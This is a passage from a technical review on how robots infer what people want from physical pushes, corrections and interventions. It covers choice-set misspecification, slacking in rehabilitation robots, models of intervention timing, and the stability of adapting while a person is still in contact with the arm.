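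In this task people usually let go very close to the goal, so there was little shortfall to learn. They had good reason to finish, because a block either fits into its hole or doesn't, and the researchers had promised a bonus for successful trials. The arm also used admittance control, which let it follow the push. A person lowering a cup against a stiff spring, with no exact height to hit, has more reason to stop early.

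Such a task would also expose a weakness in the model of the gap, which depends only on the distance and direction between the release point and the goal, not on where the push began. Suppose people correct 80 per cent of every error. Those who push the arm from the left will stop to the left of the goal, and those who push from the right will stop to the right of it. If both are equally common, the model learns that people miss by a certain amount in either direction. Its estimate of the goal becomes less certain, but the best estimate is still the point where the person let go. To learn that people stop short, the model would also need the starting point of each push as an input.

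## Telling what people want from what they can manage

Someone pushes the cup down from 40 cm to 28 cm and stops. They may be happy with 28 cm, or they may want 20 cm but lack the strength to get there. They may also have learned that the robot usually finishes the job, so they no longer push as hard. The robot should leave the cup where it is if they are happy with the height, and lower it further if they are too weak to do so themselves. If they are relying on the robot and it keeps finishing the job, their pushes may keep getting smaller.

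### When a limit looks like a wish

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) examines what happens when a robot misjudges someone's abilities. The study uses full demonstrations given with a joystick, but the same reasoning applies to pushes. In the noisily rational model, the robot compares the motion it observed with the rest of the person's choice set, which is every motion they are able to show it.

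Suppose a robot considers it equally likely that a user wants to keep the coffee in the cup or to spill it. An inexperienced user trying to keep the coffee in the cup with a joystick spills three quarters of it at best. If the robot assumes that the user could have shown it any motion, including ones that spill nothing, it will infer that they wanted to spill the coffee.

The same thing can happen with a press. Suppose someone wants the cup at 20 cm but can't press it below 28 cm, and always chooses the best height within reach. The robot's inference then depends on which heights its model counts as within that person's reach.

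| Heights in the robot's choice set | Wanted heights that would explain the press |
|---|---|
| Every height | 28 cm only |
| 28 cm and above, which is correct | 28 cm or lower |
| 28, 34 and 40 cm | Anything below 31 cm |
| 28 cm only | Any height at all |

Jonnavittula and Losey prove the general result for people who always choose the best option they have. Under each objective, the observed motion then has a probability of one if it is the best in the set, and zero otherwise. Adding options that the person didn't have can only turn ones into zeros, so the robot may rule out the true objective and become certain of a wrong one. Removing options can only turn zeros into ones, so the robot never rules out the true objective, but it learns nothing if the set contains only the observed motion. They conclude that a robot should err towards underestimating what people can do.

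This caution loses information when the person really was free to do better. Someone who could have reached any height and stopped at 28 cm has told the robot that they want the cup at 28 cm. But a robot that considers only 28, 34 and 40 cm can't distinguish this person from someone who wants the cup at 10 cm.

Noisy choices make the problem worse. Suppose the score of a height is minus its squared distance in centimetres from the height the person wants, and $\beta=0.01$. The probability of choosing 28 cm from those three heights is then 0.52 for a person who wants 28 cm, 0.77 for one who wants 20 cm and 0.92 for one who wants 10 cm. A robot that picked the most probable objective would lower the cup as far as it could.

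This argument can be reconciled with the worked model because the two address different risks. Jonnavittula and Losey want to avoid certainty about a wrong objective. The worked model supported assuming a somewhat high correction fraction, and therefore inferring less from a weak push, to keep the cup from moving too far. A robot can avoid both risks if it continues to treat lower heights as possible but doesn't move the cup below 28 cm until it has more evidence.

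### Guessing what else the person could have done

Waiting for people to reveal their choice set would take the robot too long, because they are trying to show what they want rather than everything they can do. Jonnavittula and Losey give the example of someone who wants a mug upright and can either tilt it or flip it over. With $\beta=5$, the chance that this person flips the mug at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 per cent.

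Their robot therefore starts from each demonstration and generates alternatives that would have been about as easy or easier. Some add small random errors. Others hold the joystick more steadily, or use fewer commands. To find an alternative with fewer commands, the robot solves

$$U^*=\arg\min_U\ \|\xi-g(U)\|^2+\lambda\|U\|_1^2$$

where $\xi$ is the demonstration, $g(U)$ is the motion that a series of commands $U$ produces, and $\|U\|_1$ adds up the sizes of the commands. A larger $\lambda$ gives a simpler motion that resembles the demonstration less.

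For the cup, a simpler alternative might be a press that ends at 34 cm. Since the person made the extra effort to reach 28 cm, the robot can infer that they prefer lower heights. Random variations below 28 cm, as in Mehta and Losey's method, would keep the robot from extrapolating too far.

Ten students tested the method on a seven-joint arm. Jonnavittula and Losey made each of three tasks impossible to demonstrate properly. In one, moving the arm across the table also tilted the coffee cup. In another, the students had to reach around an obstacle without being able to rotate the gripper, and in the third they had to stack a marker while the arm moved erratically. Given three to five demonstrations per task, the method estimated the objective more accurately than a standard method that assumed people could do anything. It also did better than a method that used only random variations. The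 students preferred the behaviour it produced.

These tasks suited a method that expects people to have limits, because the students couldn't demonstrate exactly what they wanted in any of them. The study therefore can't show how much is lost by being cautious with a capable user. Jonnavittula and Losey also acknowledge that their ways of generating alternatives need tuning that may depend on the environment.

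### How help reduces effort

A choice set describes what someone can do, but people also adjust how hard they try. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* (Reinkensmeyer, 2026) defines slacking as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when the error in a movement is small. The idea comes from rehabilitation, where robots help people practise moving a weakened arm or leg.

One explanation is that from each movement to the next, the nervous system reduces a weighted sum of squared error and squared effort:

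$$J=\alpha e_{i+1}^2+\beta u_{i+1}^2$$

Here $e_{i+1}$ is the error on the next movement, $u_{i+1}$ is the muscle force, and $\beta$ is now the weight on effort. Suppose the limb acts like a spring of stiffness $K$ and the person expects the outside force to stay the same. The next error will then be $e_i+(u_{i+1}-u_i)/K$, and setting the derivative of $J$ to zero gives

$$u_{i+1}=f_Hu_i-g_He_i,\qquad f_H=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta K^2},\qquad g_H=f_HK$$

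On each movement, the person responds to the last error but keeps only a fraction $f_H$ of their previous force. This fraction, the forgetting factor, is below one whenever the person prefers less effort. If a robot removes the error completely, the person's force shrinks with every movement.

*Human-robot cooperative movement training* (Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer, 2007) uses the same rule for $u_{i+1}$, but its underlying cost function also penalises changes in effort, so $f_H$ and $g_H$ can vary separately. In earlier measurements of ten people walking against a force, the researchers found averages of 0.76 for $f_H$, 0.80 newtons per centimetre for $g_H$ and 3.0 newtons per centimetre for $K$. With no error to correct, a person with these values would exert 44 per cent of their original force after three steps.

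The same values imply that people under-correct even without help. In the model, the error under a constant outside force settles at a little under half its initial size, where the person forgets as much force at each step as the error prompts them to add. This figure is rough because $g_H$ varied greatly between people.

### Withdrawing help faster than people withdraw effort

Assist-as-needed control gives people only as much help as they need to complete a movement. Emken and colleagues turned this principle into a cost for the robot, with a penalty on the person's error and another, $\lambda_R$, on the robot's own force $R$. Leaving out a term for the outside force they applied, the resulting rule is

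$$R_{i+1}=f_RR_i-g_RKe_i,\qquad f_R=\frac{f_H}{1+\lambda_RK^2}$$

Since $\lambda_R$ is positive, $f_R$ is smaller than $f_H$, so the robot has to forget faster than the person. If both respond equally strongly to errors, the force that each eventually supplies is proportional to $1/(1-f)$. With the average values and the $\lambda_R$ of 0.1 that Emken and colleagues chose, $f_R$ is 0.40, and the person supplies 2.5 times as much force as the robot. With $f_R=0.90$ instead, the robot supplies 2.4 times as much as the person.

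They tested the rule with ten healthy people on a treadmill. A robot pushed one leg upward during each step, with a peak force of about 6 per cent of body weight, so people stepped too high until they learned to push back. A second force from the same robot helped them by cancelling part of the first.

This help made people's early errors much smaller and then declined, but it never reached zero, partly because the robot kept responding to ordinary variation between steps. Emken and colleagues therefore had the robot largely ignore errors within three standard deviations of a person's usual step height. When the error was small, the rule became

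$$R_{i+1}=f_RR_i$$

and the help faded away. When the upward force suddenly stopped, people stepped too low, which showed that they had learned to counteract it. This after-effect did not differ significantly from the one after practice without help.

Four people also walked with $f_R$ set to 0.90. The robot ended up cancelling 62, 88, 99 and 117 per cent of the upward force, and the after-effect disappeared. The result supports the prediction that a robot that forgets too slowly will take over. It is weaker evidence that people withdraw effort they were already making, because the robot cancelled part of the force from the start and the walkers may never have learned to push back hard.

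### How strong is the evidence for slacking?

A study of people recovering from stroke tests this more directly. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, 2009) describes a robot that used errors in a reaching task to learn how much help each person's arm needed. People let the robot do most of the work of lifting the arm. When the researchers added a forgetting term, which reduced the robot's force whenever errors were small, people made more effort and their errors rose only slightly. At least part of their earlier low effort therefore came from relying on the robot rather than from weakness.

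The review also reports that people with spinal cord injuries used 60 per cent less energy when a stiff robot moved their legs than when therapists helped them walk. This fits the slacking hypothesis, but a stiff robot moves the legs whether or not the person tries, so the figure doesn't show how much of the drop came from people trying less.

Slacking may not affect everyone. *Neuromotor recovery from stroke* describes a model that separates the effect of help from a general failure to retain what was learned in earlier movements. Among nine people with long-term effects of stroke, only the least impaired showed significant slacking, perhaps because the others had little effort to spare. In *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises*, the help two patients needed did not increase over five trials. Slacking would have increased it, but two people are too few to show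 that the method prevents slacking.

Help can also keep people trying. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer quote a participant who had survived a stroke: "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?" Someone whose presses never get the cup low enough may also stop pressing. In *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation*, Balasubramanian (2026) includes this effect in a map of how robot-assisted therapy works. He thinks there is evidence that robotic help affects motivation and that motivation affects how much people move.

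### Estimating intention and capability together

When a person's movement departs from the robot's plan, the robot could change the plan or give more help. In *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) have a wearable robot estimate which response is appropriate. It keeps one estimate of the path the person intends and another of their capability, meaning the torque they can effectively produce in the current task.

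Evidence for a new intention comes from torque that persistently works against the robot's current plan. The robot filters out small or brief torques, since these could be noise or a bump. Evidence for a change in capability comes from electrodes over the arm muscles. The robot compares the torque $\tau$ that it calculates from the arm's movement with the torque it expects from the muscle activity:

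$$r=\tau-a\,\tau_{\max}$$

where $a$ is muscle activity as a share of its maximum and $\tau_{\max}$ is the current estimate of capability. If the muscles are 40 per cent active and $\tau_{\max}$ is 40 newton-metres, the robot expects 16. If it calculates only 10, a capability of 25 newton-metres would explain the difference.

A gate then divides the credit. If $E_p$ is the strength of the evidence for a new path and $E_c$ the strength of the evidence for a change in capability, the gate moves gradually towards

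$$\alpha^*=\frac{E_p+\tfrac12E_0}{E_p+E_c+E_0}$$

The small constant $E_0$ keeps the gate near one half when there is little evidence. If the evidence for a new path is three times as strong as the capability evidence and $E_0$ is negligible, the gate moves towards 0.75. The robot weights path corrections by $\alpha$ and capability evidence by $1-\alpha$. It helps when the task needs more than half of the person's estimated capability.

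Nine healthy people reached for low, middle and high targets with no weight, a light weight or a heavy weight on the wrist. The robot had no information about the targets or weights. For the middle target, the gate averaged 0.49 without a weight, 0.38 with the light weight and 0.40 with the heavy one, so the robot attributed more of the difference to capability when people wore a weight. Without a weight, the gate was higher for the other two targets, at 0.57 for the low one and 0.62 for the high one.

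The gap between the arm and the robot's planned path averaged 1.0 degree with the gate, 2.3 degrees when the robot made both estimates without a gate, and 7.3 degrees when its plan was fixed. The improvement from adding the gate was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The measure favours any robot that changes its plan to match the arm, because a plan that copied the arm would have no gap.

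The endpoints of the planned paths are more informative. Without a weight, the robot with the gate planned to bend the elbow to 39, 57 and 75 degrees for the three targets, and the robot without the gate planned 40, 56 and 74 degrees. Both inferred the order of the targets correctly, so the experiment supports estimating two quantities but gives little evidence that the gate helps the robot infer what people want.

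The same nine people also moved a cup before and after lifting weights to tire their arms. Their estimated capability fell from 45–47 newton-metres to 36–37, and the robot gave more help, but neither change was statistically significant ($p=0.331$ and $p=0.488$). The method adjusted help only at the elbow, although the task also involved the wrist and forearm.

"Capability" here covers more than strength. A weight on the wrist lowered the capability estimate without making anyone weaker, much as the weight of unexpected coffee in a cup can look like a push. Slacking would also be hard to detect with this method. If someone activates their muscles less and produces proportionally less torque, $r$ stays at zero and the estimate doesn't change. The electrodes can help distinguish a weak muscle from one the person is hardly using, but they can't show whether the person is content or is leaving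 the work to the robot.

The robot scales corrective torque by the person's strength at calibration and does not use its latest estimate of their capability to reinterpret a weak correction. If they tire and push half as hard, it treats the push as half as large.

### Filling in without losing the evidence

A robot that completes weak pushes saves people effort, but the slacking model predicts that people will then push more weakly. Suppose a robot starts every delivery with the cup at 40 cm, and a person who wants it at 20 cm presses it down by 12 cm. The robot adds the missing 8 cm, which leaves no error. If the person's force faded between deliveries as quickly as the walkers' did between steps, the next three presses would be 9.1, 6.9 and 5.3 cm.

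If the robot always assumes a correction fraction of 0.6, it will lower the cup by only 15 cm after the second press. The person will see that the cup is too high and have a reason to push harder again. But if the robot remembers that they wanted 20 cm and attributes the weaker press to a weaker arm, it will lower the cup the full 20 cm every time. By the fourth press, its assumed fraction will have fallen to 0.26. If the person then wants a different height, 1 cm of noise in the push will cause a 3.8 cm error in the robot's estimate, up from 1.7 cm at the start.

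No study described here has shown this when people correct a robot's objective. The stroke study shows that people can leave work to a robot and do more when it withdraws its help. The walking experiment shows that a robot can take over if it withdraws help too slowly. We don't know whether occasional one-second pushes would shrink in the same way. In both experiments the researchers set the target, whereas the robot with the cup has to infer it from the push.

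People may also push less because they have less to correct, not because they are slacking. In the experiment by Bajcsy and colleagues, people pushed less when the robot learned from them, but the robot was then doing more of what they wanted. For example, a person has no reason to push a robot that has learned the right height and already carries the cup there.

To find out why a push is weak, the robot could make its arm less stiff, as in the worked model, or withdraw some of its help. The model suggests how people would respond if each had only one reason for stopping early.

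| Why the push is weak | If the robot helps less | If the arm is softer | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is content | They don't push further | They don't move the cup further | Leave the cup there |
| Their arm is weak | They can't push much harder | They move the cup further | Complete the change |
| They rely on the robot | They push harder | They may move the cup further | Reduce help gradually |

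Both tests burden the person. If the robot cut its help from 8 cm to 3.2 cm, or 40 per cent, someone with a weak arm would be left with the cup almost 5 cm too high. A therapist may accept such errors because effort is part of the treatment. Someone who only wants coffee doesn't have that reason to work harder, so a household robot should test them rarely, and only when the cup has plenty of room.

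## When people step in, and what it means when they do not

For most of a robot's working day, nobody pushes it. The person nearby may be content, may not have looked up, or may have decided, as in the worked model, that correcting an error wasn't worth the effort. To interpret a motion that nobody corrected, a robot needs some model of what makes people intervene.

### Supervising a good robot and a poor one

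In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Shuangge Wang and colleagues asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm that put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. Each person watched 64 trials (3,840 in all) and could take hold of the arm whenever they chose. Half of them had a good robot, which would have succeeded in 75 per cent of trials if left alone, and the rest had a poor one, which would have succeeded in 25 per cent. In trials it was going to fail, the robot headed for either a hole of the wrong colour or a spot near the right hole.

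The robots also moved in three styles. Predictable motion took a short, efficient path. Legible motion exaggerated its direction so that an observer could tell early where it was going, and illegible motion started towards holes other than the one the robot would use. Ten people took part in each of the six conditions. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that successful trials would earn them a bonus. In fact, the robot followed fixed plans, and everyone received the full bonus.

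People corrected the good robot earlier than the poor one, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and therefore to correct it later and miss more of its errors. With legible motion, people took hold of the good robot after an average of 13.6 seconds, with 16 per cent of its path left, and the poor one after 14.8 seconds, with 4 per cent left. The pattern was similar with predictable motion, but the researchers report no such difference with illegible motion.

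People missed 11.3 per cent of necessary corrections with the poor robot and 2.8 per cent with the good one ($p<0.0001$). When the robot was going to succeed without help, they still corrected the poor one in 2.0 per cent of trials and the good one in 9.8 per cent ($p=0.017$).

Shuangge Wang and colleagues explain these results by people's expectations. Someone who expects a lot from a robot steps in at the first sign that it may fall short. Someone working with a robot that performs poorly lets doubtful behavior pass until the robot is clearly about to fail, and by then it may be too late to step in.

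Fatigue doesn't seem to explain the missed corrections, although it was a plausible cause. People with the poor robot corrected it about 47 times each, compared with 18 times for the good one, and the grip experiments showed that tired people turn down efforts they could still manage. But people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second ($p=0.0095$). Leaving out the first 32 trials lowers the rate of missed corrections for the poor robot from 11.3 to 8.2 per cent, whereas growing fatigue should have raised it. This is a weak test, because admittance control made the arm easy to move and practice may have hidden a small effect.

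Effort could also affect when people step in, even if no one gets tired. A person who has to correct three trials out of four can save work by letting the robot carry the block most of the way and nudging it at the end. They would then correct a poorly performing robot late, whatever they expected of it.

### A conflict in the figures

The missed-correction rates don't agree with other figures in the same study. Let $p$ be the share of trials in which the robot is going to fail, $m$ the share of those failures that people miss, and $u$ the share of successes that they correct unnecessarily. Among the trials that nobody corrects, the share of failures is then

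$$\frac{mp}{mp+(1-u)(1-p)}$$

With the published rates, this comes to about 26 per cent for the poor robot and 1 per cent for the good one, but the study reports 4.1 and 7.1 per cent. The number of corrections doesn't fit either. The poor robot was going to fail in 1,440 trials, so if people missed 11.3 per cent of these, they would have made about 1,290 corrections, including the unnecessary ones, but the study reports 1,411.

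The figures would nearly agree if someone had swapped the two robots' labels for both missed corrections and failures among uncorrected trials. With the labels switched back, the formula would give 7.9 per cent for the poor robot and 4.0 per cent for the good one, close to the reported 7.1 and 4.1. The expected number of corrections to the poor robot would be 1,409. Swapping the names of the two measures instead would make the figures agree about as well.

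Either change would mean that people missed a larger share of the good robot's failures, as the researchers originally predicted. We can't tell what happened without the raw data, so the missed-correction result only weakly supports the explanation based on expectations. The results on timing and unnecessary corrections support it better, although they may not be independent of each other. People probably misjudge a motion most often while its destination is still unclear. If so, the unnecessary corrections came early and made the good robot's average correction time earlier.

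### Does a more precise correction take more effort?

Many methods for learning from pushes assume that people trade precision against effort. Shuangge Wang and colleagues tested this by calculating the rank correlation between effort and precision in each condition. For effort, they measured the torque that people applied throughout their first correction in each trial. For precision, they combined the errors in the gripper's position and rotation at the end of that correction.

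| Motion | Good robot | Poor robot |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Illegible | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Legible | 0.07 | 0.01 |

All six correlations are positive, which the researchers take as support for the trade-off. But even at a correlation of 0.18, the ranking by effort accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the ranking by precision. Given the number of corrections, only the two largest correlations differ clearly from zero.

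With the poor robot, the correlation was significantly weaker for legible motion than for predictable motion ($p=0.0075$). The researchers conclude that effort is an unreliable guide to precision in that condition. However, that $p$-value was the smallest of 11 comparisons. If all 11 count as one family, their stated method for handling multiple tests would require a value below 0.0045 for significance.

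A correlation across corrections also can't show whether people make a trade-off. In the worked model, a person who always removes 60 per cent of an error presses the cup down by 6 cm when it is 10 cm too high and by 12 cm when it is 20 cm too high, which leaves errors of 4 and 8 cm. This person weighs effort against error every time, but their harder pushes end less precisely, so effort and precision are negatively correlated.

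Suppose two people both face an error of 20 cm, and one removes half of it while the other removes 80 per cent. The second person pushes harder and ends more precisely, perhaps because they are more conscientious. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on whether the corrections differ mainly in the size of the error or in who made them. Careful positioning also takes time, and the study's measure of effort adds up torque over time, so slow corrections can score as effortful even if nobody pushes hard.

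The arm in this study was equally easy to move in every condition. A better test would vary only the effort needed to move it. If people correct the same arm less precisely when it is stiffer, they are giving up precision to save effort.

The statistics have another weakness, which the researchers acknowledge. For timing and for the correlations, they treated 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent, but someone who tends to wait will do so repeatedly. If a tenth of the variation in timing comes from lasting differences between people, 47 corrections from one person tell us about as much about the average as eight corrections from eight different people. Treating every correction as independent greatly overstates the amount of evidence, so the $p$-values are too small. The difference in how much of the path remained was large enough that it would probably still be significant in a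 stricter analysis, but the difference between the correlations may not be. The tests of missed and unnecessary corrections avoid the problem because they use one rate per person.

### Learning from the moment of intervention

If people respond to what a robot is doing, the robot may be able to infer something about their goal from when they step in. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald tested this on the same block task, using data from 120 people who made 3,585 corrections in 7,435 trials.

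They trained a transformer, a neural network suited to sequences, to predict when people would intervene. For each moment of the planned motion, it receives seven features that describe how the motion relates to a possible goal. These include whether the arm is heading straight for the goal, how steadily it is moving, and how closely it follows the smooth path that a person might expect. For each possible goal $g$, the network estimates $F_g(t)$, the probability that the person will have intervened by time $t$. The probability of an intervention at one particular time step is the difference

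$$P(t\mid g)=F_g(t)-F_g(t-1)$$

Bayes' rule then turns a prediction about timing into an inference about the goal. If the arm is heading straight for the blue hole and someone grabs it halfway, they probably didn't want the blue hole. The robot gives more weight to goals that would have made someone likely to intervene at that moment.

The robot can combine this with $\hat c$, its prediction from the start of the push of where the person will let go, by multiplying the two sources of evidence:

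$$P(g\mid t,\hat c)\propto P(t\mid g)^{0.8}\,P(\hat c\mid g)^{0.2}$$

The exponents determine how much each source counts. The researchers tried values between 0.1 and 0.9 for timing, and 0.8 gave the best results. Suppose the start of the push makes a red hole twice as likely as a green one, but an intervention at that moment would be four times as likely if the person wanted green. With that value, the combined probability of green is about 72 per cent.

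For corrections that began in the first 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the path, combining the two sources gave significantly better estimates of the goal than either source alone. When the researchers also included later corrections, the combination did worse than the start of the push alone. People who intervene that late often grasp the arm close to the goal, so the position of their hand already shows where the goal is.

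Most people intervened late. Only about a quarter of the corrections in this data set began before the last tenth of the path, so timing helped with a minority of them. An early guess is also most useful for those corrections, because the robot still has time to act on it.

Timing did not help the robot learn finer constraints, such as exactly where a block must be to drop into its hole. When the researchers used the actual release point instead of a prediction, that point was already so close to the goal that adding timing brought no improvement at any cut-off.

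When someone stops pressing a cup down halfway, the release point is less informative, so the timing of the correction might add more information. A person who reaches for the arm when the cup is 5 cm too high probably cares more about the height, or minds the effort less, than one who waits until it is 15 cm too high. No experiment described here has tested whether timing helps a robot estimate the missing part of a correction.

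The timing model also gives some idea of what people react to. It predicted interventions better than a version that used only path efficiency, the feature that stood in for the noisily rational model. Removing distance to the goal from the seven features improved the predictions for all but the latest corrections. People may pay more attention to whether the robot is moving as they expect than to how far it still has to go.

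### A price for stepping in

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, put the cost of intervening directly into a model of when people do it. Let $Q_h$ be the value of what the person would do if they took over, and $\bar Q_r$ the average value of what they expect the robot to do. The probability that they step in is

$$P(\text{intervene})=\Phi\big(Q_h-\bar Q_r-c\big)$$

where $c$ is larger when intervening takes more effort. The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts 0 into a probability of 50 per cent, 2 into 98 per cent and $-2$ into 2 per cent.

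Suppose the person's own action would be 3 points better than what they expect from the robot. With $c=1$, they almost always step in, and with $c=5$ they almost never do. When nobody intervenes, the robot can infer that what the person expected from it was probably not much more than $c$ points worse than the person's own action. This is close to approval if $c$ is small, but if $c$ is large, the robot may be doing quite badly.

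Korkmaz and Bıyık's method, MILE, trains two networks together, one to predict what the person would do and one to predict what the person expects the robot to do. Both learn from the moments when the person left the robot alone as well as from interventions. Some earlier methods treated the robot's uncorrected actions as good examples to copy, weighting them in various ways. When a real robot arm had to push an octagonal block through a matching hole, MILE reached a success rate of 80 per cent after four rounds of three attempts.

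In a further study with ten people, the model predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network did. But this doesn't show that $c$ measures effort. The researchers set $c$ by hand, at values from 3 to 150 depending on the task, because it has to match the scale of the other quantities. People also took over with a game controller rather than by pushing the robot.

Korkmaz and Bıyık name two further limits of their model. It uses only the current state, although people may wait to see whether a robot recovers. It also assumes that people know how the robot will behave, which is doubtful for someone new to the robot.

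### Steady decline, or a peak and a drop

Wang and Fitzgerald use the robot's motion before an intervention as well as the correction itself. Their 876 corrections come from the same block task, all from the first 90 per cent of the path. They compare each corrected motion with the one it replaced, and they also compare moments of the robot's motion before the intervention with each other, under two rival hypotheses.

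The steady-decline hypothesis holds that the robot's behaviour gets worse in the person's eyes from each moment to the next, until they step in at time $t_c$:

$$V(x_t)>V(x_{t+1})\quad\text{for all }t<t_c$$

Here $V$ is the value a neural network learns to assign to the robot's state $x_t$. On this view, someone who watches a cup rise from 20 to 35 cm likes each new height less than the last.

Under the peak-and-drop hypothesis, the value rises to a peak and then falls. For example, the robot might make good progress carrying the cup towards the table, then lift it too high. Nobody can observe when the peak occurred, so the training procedure alternates between estimating when each motion peaked and adjusting the network to fit those estimates.

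The networks had two tasks, inferring the goal of a correction and predicting how many seconds remained before the person intervened. The table shows results from the stage in which the researchers compared designs, and lower numbers are better.

| Source of the comparisons | Divergence from the true goal | Error in predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected against planned motion, moment by moment | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
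| Before the intervention, steady decline | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Before the intervention, peak and drop | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

Corrections were a better guide to the goal than the motion that preceded them, but a worse guide to timing. On both tasks, the model in which people's opinions decline steadily did better than the one in which they peak and then drop. This doesn't prove that opinions fall steadily, since the peak model also has to estimate an extra unknown for every motion and may have done so badly.

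Wang and Fitzgerald then combined two networks, one trained on the steady-decline comparisons and one on the corrections. The combination did significantly better on both tasks than a baseline they had adapted from MILE ($p<0.001$). It was not significantly better than the corrections network alone at inferring goals, or than the steady-decline network alone at predicting timing, so its advantage is that it does both well. When the corrections came from people who were not in the training data, the MILE baseline became significantly worse at inferring goals, but the combination did not. The baseline replaced MILE's models of behaviour with networks that assign values, so these results test the original method only indirectly.

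When the researchers shuffled the order of the values, five of the six models they compared became worse at predicting the time of the intervention, so the history of the motion evidently matters. But every motion in the data ended in a correction, and the forecasts used the true goal. The networks learned to predict when a person would step in, not whether they would.

In a third account of timing, *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that people tended to take over after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed. The study recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot in three manipulation tasks, and used a separately trained value function to judge the robot's behaviour. Relative to the best available actions, the robot's actions were about as good when people intervened as when they didn't. Its progress over several steps distinguished those moments much better.

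This is a problem for models such as MILE that use only the current state. It also differs from steady decline, because a robot that hesitates over the table may not be making anything worse. But the value function came from a trained robot, and the people may have seen the situation differently.

People also differ in how long they wait before stepping in. In interviews for *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices described waiting for clear signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped moving. Experienced operators gave a robot more time to work on its own and stepped in when it was inefficient or failing. A lack of intervention could therefore mean different things depending on who was watching.

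### When silence means approval

The formula for failures among uncorrected trials also shows when a robot can treat the lack of a correction as approval. Suppose an attentive person misses 10 per cent of wrong motions when the arm is easy to move and 50 per cent when it is stiff, and corrects 5 per cent of good motions in both cases. Someone who isn't watching corrects nothing. The table gives the probability that an uncorrected motion was wrong.

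| Person | Robot that is wrong 25% of the time | Robot that is wrong 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive, easy arm | 3% | 24% |
| Attentive, stiff arm | 15% | 61% |
| Not watching | 25% | 75% |

When a person is paying attention and the arm is easy to move, the lack of a correction is strong evidence that a usually reliable robot did the right thing. If the robot is unreliable, there is still a one in four chance that it was wrong. If the person isn't watching, the lack of a correction doesn't change the probability of an error.

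A robot's record affects how people supervise it, so the rate of missed corrections will change as the robot improves. Shuangge Wang and colleagues advise researchers to be more cautious about treating silence as approval when the robot is highly competent. That advice draws on the reported share of failures among uncorrected trials, which is one of the conflicting figures. The difference between the two robots on this measure also disappeared when the researchers left out the first eight trials. People could overlook a larger share of a good robot's errors and still have more reason to trust it when no one corrects it, because it makes fewer errors to begin with.

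The robot's record of success has to be based on something other than a lack of corrections. If it counts every uncorrected motion as a success, it will conclude that it is reliable and then treat the next lack of correction as even stronger evidence of success. It could instead check whether the block went into the hole, or occasionally ask the person. For a preference such as the height of a cup, where no sensor can detect success, asking may be the only independent check.

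Even when a robot has good reason to treat a lack of intervention as approval, it learns only that the person saw no error they would have bothered to correct. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) treats this as a general problem, because many behaviours may avoid interventions and some perform the task better than others. If a cup is 3 cm too high and the person ignores errors that small, the robot may reasonably keep that height for now, but it shouldn't infer that the person prefers it to a height 3 cm lower.

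The robot could learn more from how the same person responded to the same error before. If they pushed the cup down from 40 cm this morning but leave it at 40 cm this afternoon, they may have changed their mind, or they may be tired or holding a newspaper with both hands. If the arm is as stiff as before and the robot can't tell whether they are looking, the morning's push is still better evidence of what they want than the afternoon's inaction.

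## Adapting safely while the person is still pushing

Once a robot has worked out what a push means, it can wait to act until the person lets go, or it can change its plan while their hand is still on the arm, as the robot of Bajcsy and colleagues does. Adapting during contact spares the person from holding the cup down against the old plan. But it also changes the force they feel, and the robot may mistake their reaction for a new correction. Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis (2025), in *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction*, describe contact as a channel through which both partners convey their intentions, and warn that a mismatch can make the coupled system unstable.

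### How the robot's response becomes a new correction

Suppose the arm has a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and plans to carry the cup at 40 cm, while the person wants it at 20 cm. They press with 12 newtons, which holds the cup at 28 cm. The robot treats this as the full correction and moves its plan to 28 cm, so the virtual spring no longer pushes back. The person keeps pressing with 12 newtons until they notice, and the cup sinks to 16 cm. The robot measures another displacement of 12 cm and moves its plan to 16 cm, which is 4 cm lower than the person wanted.

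A simple model shows when this loop settles. Let $e_n$ be the gap between the planned and the wanted height after $n$ updates. Each press removes a fraction $k$ of the gap the person is reacting to, and the robot moves its plan by $g$ times the press. With $c=gk$,

$$e_{n+1}=e_n-c\,e_{n-m}$$

where $m$ is the number of updates by which the person's reaction lags. The table gives the planned height in centimetres.

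| Update | $c=0.6$, no delay | $c=0.6$, one update late | $c=1$, one update late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 28 | 28 | 20 |
| 2 | 23.2 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 21.3 | 11.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 20.5 | 13.6 | 20 |
| 5 | 20.2 | 18.9 | 40 |

The last column describes a robot that knows the person's correction fraction exactly and completes every push. If it did this only once, after the person let go, it would put the cup at the right height. When it does this during contact and the person reacts one update late, its plan swings between 40 cm and the tabletop without settling.

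In general the swings die out only if

$$c<2\sin\frac{\pi}{4m+2}$$

The limit on $c$ is 2 without a delay and 1 with a delay of one update. If the robot updates 60 times a second and the person takes a fifth of a second to react, the delay is 12 updates and the limit is about 0.13. To avoid any overshoot, $c$ has to stay below about 0.03. A learning rate that works well for one update per push can therefore be far too high for a robot that learns continuously.

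Real people also tense up, let go or change their minds, so these limits are only rough. Waiting to adapt until the person lets go breaks the feedback loop between person and robot, because the person is no longer pushing in response to the robot's changes. A robot that needs to adapt sooner can wait longer between updates than a person takes to respond.

### Push, collision or trapped hand

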